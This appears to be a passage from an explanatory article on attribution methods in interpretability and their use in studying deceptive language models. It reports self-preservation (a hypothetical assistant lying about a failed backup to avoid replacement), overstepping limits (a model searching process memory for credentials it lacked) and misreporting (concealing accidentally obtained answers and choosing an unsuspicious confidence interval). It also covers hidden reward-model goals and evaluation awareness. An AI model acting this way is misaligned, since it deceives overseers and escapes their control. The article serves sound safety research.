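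The theorem applies to any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently near the input than further away, as neural networks generally are.

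The proof works by constructing models with the same score and opposite behaviour. Here is a simple case with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Function | Value at 0 | Value at 1 | Score | Effect of raising $x$ slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $4x$ up to $x = 0.5$, then $3 - 2x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

Completeness forces both scores to be 1, so no rule that sees only the score can tell the functions apart. In the theorem's terms, any such rule satisfies

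$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two quantities are the rule's worst-case rates of correct answers for the two kinds of behaviour. A coin flip already achieves equality.

The theorem shows that satisfying completeness and linearity does not make an attribution score informative about the function's behaviour near the input. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity. A score of 1 still correctly measures how much the function rose between 0 and 1.

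Local questions can still be answered in several ways despite the theorem. Attributions can identify the behaviour of linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A user can also run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the model's output cannot change too steeply.

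The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks could still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

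Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then optimising for it directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues say that Matryoshka Attribution does this, and that the theorem does not apply because the method learns only a ranking. However, users must still choose the loss and the matched prompts, so the result still depends on a target and a baseline.

### Planted mechanisms and held-out interventions

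One partial remedy is to test methods on a model whose mechanism is already known, like the digit classifier that relied on a bright corner. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known circuit for indirect object identification. They could then check directly whether a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others, without ablating anything. The table compares attribution patching with three baselines. The last column gives the probability that a connection in the planted circuit outranks one outside it:

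| Baseline for attribution | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

Matched prompts did best on both ordinary models, where the test also ablates with matched prompts. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this, partly because the attribution and the test use similar settings. The advantage disappeared on the planted circuit. That result comes from one model, and the differences in the last column are small, but it suggests that some of the advantage came from using the same baseline as the test.

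Even when researchers plant a mechanism in a model, the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only each character's position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. The connection is unnecessary under resample ablation, which leaves the information intact because the positions are the same in every prompt. Three circuit-finding algorithms based on resample ablation seemed to make mistakes when researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three perfectly recovered the resample-ablation circuit.

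Another remedy is to test an attribution with interventions that were not used to produce it. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement. They computed attributions from a zero baseline, then tested the resulting circuits with mean ablation on held-out sentences. Circuits made of neurons were still about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder latents, so that finding did not depend on using the same baseline for attribution and testing.

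An intervention is more informative when researchers can predict the specific new answer it should produce, not just that the answer will get worse. In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues test whether a model's activations represent the carried 1 in addition. They run the model on 17 + 25 and insert the relevant activations from 30 + 47, which needs no carry. If those activations represent only the carry, the answer should change from 42 to 32. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce exactly 32. With directions trained for this purpose, Llama-3.1 8B gave the predicted answers 65% of the time at the best layer, so the carry explains much, but not all, of what those directions do.

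## What attribution has shown about deception and hidden goals

In an addition problem, researchers know which intermediate step to look for and which answer an intervention should produce. Deception is harder to study because a model can give a false answer for many reasons. It may not know the fact, may be playing a character, or may be following a habit triggered by a phrase in the prompt. It may also be engaging in strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome.

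### Four computations behind a lie

Suppose a company's AI assistant runs the nightly backups. The log in its prompt shows that last night's backup failed, and its instructions state that the company will replace the assistant if a backup fails. A manager asks whether the backup succeeded, and the model answers "Yes". If this is a strategic lie, it involves at least four computations:

- representing the truth, which is that the backup failed
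- judging the situation, in which the manager doesn't know this and an honest answer would be costly
- choosing to mislead
- wording the answer.

The baseline could be neutral, such as average activations over general text, or it could be a matched honest prompt. The matched prompt has the same log and question, but its instructions are that the company will simply rerun a failed backup, so the model answers "No". The table lists the computations that each target could expose, inferred from how the methods work rather than from experiments.

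| Target | Neutral baseline | Matched honest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Yes" | Mostly wording, such as the cue to answer yes or no | Situation, choice and the final step that produces "Yes" |
| Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" | Truth (as a push towards "No"), situation and choice | Situation, choice and the final step that produces "Yes" |
| Log-probability of a sampled lie minus that of a sampled honest answer | Truth, situation and choice, plus differences in wording | Situation and choice, plus differences in wording |
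| Share of sampled answers that mislead the manager | Truth, situation and choice, averaged over many wordings | Situation and choice, averaged over many wordings |
| Probe score for "the backup failed" | Truth | Almost nothing, because the log is the same |

The last column doesn't show how the truth about the backup affects the answer, because both prompts contain the same log. To measure that effect, a different matched prompt could keep the threat of replacement but change the log to show a successful backup, which would make "Yes" an honest answer. If the same components produce "Yes" in both cases, the log may not be affecting the answer, and the apparent lie may be a habitual response to the threat.

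A truth probe has the opposite weakness, because the model's answer may not depend on the representation that the probe detects.

### OpenAI's comparison of good and bad answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, an OpenAI study, used a target like the one in the third row. They looked for latents that made a model favour a bad answer over a good one to the same prompt. Let $a_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$ in a middle layer, $d_i$ the direction of latent $i$, and $L$ the cross-entropy loss on an answer $C$. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average activation over a large set of prompts. The latent's part of the activation is $s = a_t \cdot d_i$, and its average value is $\bar{s} = \bar{a} \cdot d_i$. The latent's effect is the change in loss when the average replaces the actual value:

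$$\Delta_{i,t} = L(\bar{s}) - L(s)$$

This is mean ablation. OpenAI typically uses sparse autoencoders with 2 million latents, far too many to ablate one by one, so the study estimated the effect from the gradient $g_t = \nabla_{a_t} L$:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

A positive score means that removing the latent would raise the loss, so the latent made the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, subtracted the scores for a good answer $C'$, and averaged the result over many pairs.

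The prompt's activations are the same for both answers, because the model reads the prompt before it writes anything. Only the gradients differ, so the subtraction is equivalent to using a single target:

$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = \big(\nabla_{a_t}[L(C') - L(C)] \cdot d_i\big)\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

This target is the log-probability of the bad answer minus that of the good one.

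OpenAI had fine-tuned the first model to give inaccurate health information, and the model then misbehaved more widely. It wrote 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers. The second model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. It wrote 148 pairs of appropriate and undesirable answers.

In each case, Dupre la Tour and Mossing took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution and steered with them one at a time. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model to see whether the bad behaviour became rarer, and amplified it in a well-behaved model to see whether the behaviour appeared. Many latents passed these checks.

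Dupre la Tour and Mossing repeated the checks with the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one, OpenAI's earlier way of choosing candidates. In both cases, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. They did not find this surprising, because a latent's activation can differ between the models without affecting the answer. Attribution also works when there is no well-behaved model to compare with.

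The same latent ranked first on the attribution list in both cases. Amplifying it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, a larger effect than amplifying any other latent on either list. This latent promotes words like "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", and it fires most strongly on heated political writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature.

The steering figures are hard to interpret because a grader might mark inflammatory text as misaligned regardless of what caused the original bad answers. The attribution scores are better evidence, since they come from answers the model gave without steering, but the latent seems to represent tone rather than intention.

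Neither case is strategic deception. A model can give bad health advice or agree too readily without representing the truth or trying to create a false belief.

### Why the answers should come from the model itself

Dupre la Tour and Mossing suggest using on-policy completions, answers sampled from the model under study, because attribution measures contribution and not just sensitivity. If a researcher writes a lie that the model would never tell, the method still returns scores, but those scores explain only why the text was not even less likely. The study does not compare on-policy completions with pre-written answers experimentally.

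On-policy pairs need prompts that sometimes lead to a good answer and sometimes to a bad one. If the model always lies in response to a prompt, there is no honest answer to compare the lie with.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, show that the contrast can also come from comparing prompts. They studied a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Their target was the sum of the five highest logits just before the answer begins, which has nothing to do with harm in particular. But they ran the attribution on about 150 versions of the prompt, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 88.5%, and grouped neurons with similar roles. Two groups stood out:

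| Neurons | Harmful answers with neurons off | Harmful answers with neurons doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Group that responds to "pills" | 88% | 20% |
| Group that responds to "ridiculous" | 12% | 90% |

With no neurons changed, 28% of answers were harmful. One group of neurons seems to redirect the model to safe advice, and a second seems to make it comply. Switching off a third group also stopped every harmful answer, but that group seemed to handle instruction-following in general. A component's large effect on a harmful behaviour therefore doesn't show that the component is specific to that behaviour.

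### Commitment during reasoning

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's method scores only the tokens of the prompt, so it cannot locate a decision that the model makes while it reasons. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) looked for such decisions in five simulated settings, including a bluffing card game and a used-car sale. Deceiving gave the models an advantage in these settings, but no prompt told them to do it. The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after selected sentences, sampled 50 continuations from each point, and measured the share that ended in deception. They called a sentence a commitment point if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

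Between 16% and 58% of deceptive reasoning traces had such a sentence, depending on the model. On average, it came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning.

Merrill and Srivastava then used attribution patching to rank attention heads. The target was the log-probability of the deceptive sentence, and the baseline was an honest sentence that the model had sampled after the same earlier reasoning. In the card game, they chose the smallest set of heads that, when patched, at least halved the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens. This took 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of those in each model. Patching the same heads in the other four settings lowered the probability by 31% to 77%. Patching random heads typically lowered it by less than 15%, although the drop reached about 27% in one model.

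This target does not separate the choice to deceive from the wording. The honest sentence uses different words, and for that reason alone its activations may make the words of the deceptive sentence less likely. Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had less effect, but they also came from different contexts. A fairer control would use a differently worded deceptive sentence that comes after the same reasoning.

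A steering test avoids this problem because it measures whether the model goes on to deceive. In one model, Merrill and Srivastava took the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the chosen heads and added it while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. Average deception across the five settings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. This modest drop suggests that the heads influence more than the wording of one sentence.

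### A model with a hidden goal

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the effects of a hidden goal whose origin they knew. Their colleagues had trained a model on documents about supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents. Training penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it learned to conceal its motives.

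The researchers built attribution graphs with the first token of the odd behaviour as the target. They also found several latents related to reward-model biases, and checked the graphs by suppressing them:

| Behaviour | Target | Result of suppressing the bias latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ends a poem with a rhyme about the poem | "And", the first word of the rhyme | Probability of the rhyme falls from about 48% to 12% |
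| Lists law schools, then tells the user to call 911 | First word after the list | Mentions of 911 fall from 42% to 6% |
| Names chocolate as the best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | Answer changes to "vegetables" |

Training had never rewarded the first two behaviours, so the bias latents seem to serve a general strategy of pleasing reward models. By contrast, training had rewarded the chocolate answer, and most of the support for "Chocolate" came from latents for ordinary cooking, with only a weak contribution from the bias latents. The model had apparently learned a separate habit of mentioning chocolate in recipes. The graphs could therefore help distinguish a goal from a habit, although both led to behaviour that would please a reward model.

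The result depended on the choice of baseline. The main bias latent was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. An attribution graph compares each latent with zero, so a latent that is always active can still get credit. If the baseline were another conversation with the same model, the latent would be active in both and its score could be close to zero. Using an average over many conversations as the baseline could hide it in the same way. Comparing matched prompts can therefore miss a goal that is present in every conversation.

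The single-token target worked because each behaviour began at a recognisable point and the researchers already knew the goal. They had found the bias latents before checking whether these appeared in the graphs. When Anthropic later replicated the hidden-goal model, the researchers again found a relevant latent but were unsure whether it would have helped auditors who did not know what to look for.

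The 2025 work also examined a case where Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning was misleading. A user gave the model a maths problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The last step was to multiply an intermediate value by 5, and the model wrote that this value was 0.8. The graph showed that 0.8 came from the suggested answer and the coming multiplication by 5, so the model had worked backwards from the user's hint. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written working changed to match. This shows that the stated reasoning was false, but not that the model was trying to mislead the user.

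### Claude Mythos Preview

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using similar tools on early versions of a model it was developing for real use. The researchers sometimes chose which latents to study by computing gradient attributions from the model's outputs to the latents. The card does not specify the targets or baselines. Most of its evidence comes from which latents were active and what happened when the researchers steered with them.

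In one session, the model could not sign a code change because it lacked the credentials, so it searched the memory of a running process for them. A latent for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Suppressing this latent made the model stay with ordinary methods. Strongly amplifying it also reduced the searching, but only because the model refused the task as unsafe. In some other sessions, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and stronger amplification led to refusals.

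A single attribution score cannot describe an effect that rises and then falls as steering strength increases. A gradient-based score would be positive before the peak, zero at the peak, and negative after it, so a researcher has to steer at several strengths to see the full pattern.

The card also supports OpenAI's preference for attribution over differences in activation. Anthropic found no clear correlation between how much a latent's activation changed during post-training and the effect of steering with it. The effects of individual latents also often changed during training.

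Differences in activation did match the steering results for directions that represent emotions. Directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" were more active before destructive actions, and adding them made such actions more likely, apparently because the model deliberated less. So a difference in activation can point to a cause, but confirming the cause requires a separate test.

The clearest case of concealment involved a database that contained the answer to the model's task. The model had instructions not to read certain records, but an overly broad search returned the answer by accident. The model submitted the answer without disclosing this, and chose a confidence interval that would not look suspicious. No concerning latents were active during the search. Latents for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion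 and strategic manipulation were active as the model chose the interval. This sequence fits the idea that the model uses separate computations to recognise the situation and to choose to mislead. But Anthropic reports no steering or ablation for this episode, so it is not clear whether these latents caused the cover-up.

Anthropic used the same kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports a similar pattern in Mythos 5, a later model. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. This is evidence about how the model judges the situation, but it does not by itself show that the model intends to deceive anyone.

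### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. Researchers call this ability "evaluation awareness", and it is part of situational awareness.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe from the difference in activations between prompts that mention a test and similar prompts that don't. The probe was somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with judgements from an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in words. The verbalizer can invent details, so the disagreement does not show which method was wrong. An attribution targeting this probe's score would explain whatever the probe detects, including the noise.

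Steering gave more direct evidence about behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to testing and monitoring, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly through more cooperation with misuse, with a limited effect on deception. In two other episodes, the verbalizer's output suggested that the model was thinking about a grader it did not mention, but Anthropic did not test whether this affected its behaviour.

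In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) traced evaluation awareness to words in the prompt. They asked two small models, Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium, to classify 300 prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment". Their target was the logit of "Evaluation" minus that of "Deployment", and they used integrated gradients with a zero-embedding baseline and 50 steps. They discarded the scores for the words that posed the question and kept only those for the prompt being classified.

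In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, much of it from features such as multiple-choice formatting. In Phi-3 Medium, the figure was about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that larger models rely more on the overall context, but this comparison covers only two models. They also designed the 300 prompts around formatting and artificial-looking details, so the high scores for these features are less surprising. The zero baseline is another reason for doubt, because it can overstate the importance of early tokens.

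A more basic limitation is that the target is the model's answer to a direct question. Attributing that answer can show which words help a model recognise a test when asked, but not whether the model considers the matter during an ordinary task. Singh and Chaudhary's check has the same limitation. Rewriting prompts to avoid the high-scoring features changed the model's answer from "Evaluation" to "Deployment" in 48.2% of cases on average across six models, and adding steering raised this to 70.6%. Neither figure shows that the models behaved differently on the task in the prompt. A better target for studying that behaviour would be the difference between what the model does in a test and in normal use, using two prompts that differ only in the words that reveal the test.

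### The problem of labels

To compare deceptive answers with honest ones, researchers have to decide which answers are deceptive. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the examples of strategic deception they need, because whether an answer counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes and intends.

One difficulty is distinguishing strategic deception from a learned habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The model could be planning to evade monitoring, or it could just have learned to write critically about some nationalities.

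Another difficulty is role-play. MASK, a common honesty benchmark, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and expression as if it were writing fiction. MASK would count this answer as dishonest, even though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone.

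A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They suggest that Gemini may have accepted the claim, in which case "I am Qwen" was not a lie.

Swapping the labels on a random share $q$ of the answer pairs multiplies each latent's expected score by $1 - 2q$. With $q = 0.2$, expected scores fall to 60% of their original values and their ranking stays the same, though the estimates become noisier. But if every "deceptive" answer is role-play, latents for fiction may score highest, and adding more pairs of the same kind won't help.

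Merrill and Srivastava avoid human judgement by computing labels from the state of each simulated setting, but these labels don't establish intent. In their maze game, any advice that doesn't follow a shortest path counts as deceptive, even if it is an honest mistake. Researchers could also label only the cases where a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, but it leaves out deception that the model never puts into words, for which internal methods may be most needed.

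Some researchers recommend varying the prompt to see whether a behaviour depends on what the model believes about its audience. The varied prompts could also serve as baselines for attribution.

### A deceptive mechanism and the model's own goal

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran this kind of test on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model played a trading system that had acted on an insider tip, and a manager asked whether it had received non-public information. The manager already knew about the tip in one version of the prompt and knew only what the report would say in the other. When the manager did not know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on phrasing. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively worded questions, but only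 8 and 1 for negatively worded ones.

These two prompts would make a good baseline and input for studying the choice to mislead, because the tip, the role and the question stay the same and the main change is whether a false answer could fool anyone. With the logit of the false answer minus that of the true one as the target, researchers could use attribution to look for the components that respond to this change. Shkolnikov measured the models' preferences but did not measure the components behind them.

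Shkolnikov also shows why an on-policy lie may not be the model's most likely answer. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a less likely answer sometimes appears. In a test with simple factual records, the models sometimes gave the false answer even when they had assigned the true one a higher logit. A researcher could mistake this chance result for a deliberate lie. Checking that the logit difference favours the lie before computing an attribution would avoid this mistake.

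Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a reason to hide the tip, and in another condition also told them to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. This instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the goal and circumstances alone were not equivalent to supplying the strategy. Shkolnikov concludes that even a proven deceptive mechanism does not establish that the model has a deceptive goal of its own, because the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software may have supplied it.

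Attribution within a trained model can show that a representation of a goal affected an answer, but not how the model acquired that goal. Tracing behaviour to training data can sometimes help explain this. Anthropic linked some of Mythos Preview's aggressive actions to post-training data that had reinforced very similar ones, in some cases just by searching for matching text.

But a goal can be dangerous even if it didn't originate in the model. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained the hidden goal into their model, which then pursued it in ways they had never rewarded and concealed it when asked. Knowing where a goal came from helps researchers decide how to remove it. Whether the model is safe to use depends more on whether the goal affects its behaviour across many situations, which researchers can test with attribution and steering even when they don't know the goal's origin.
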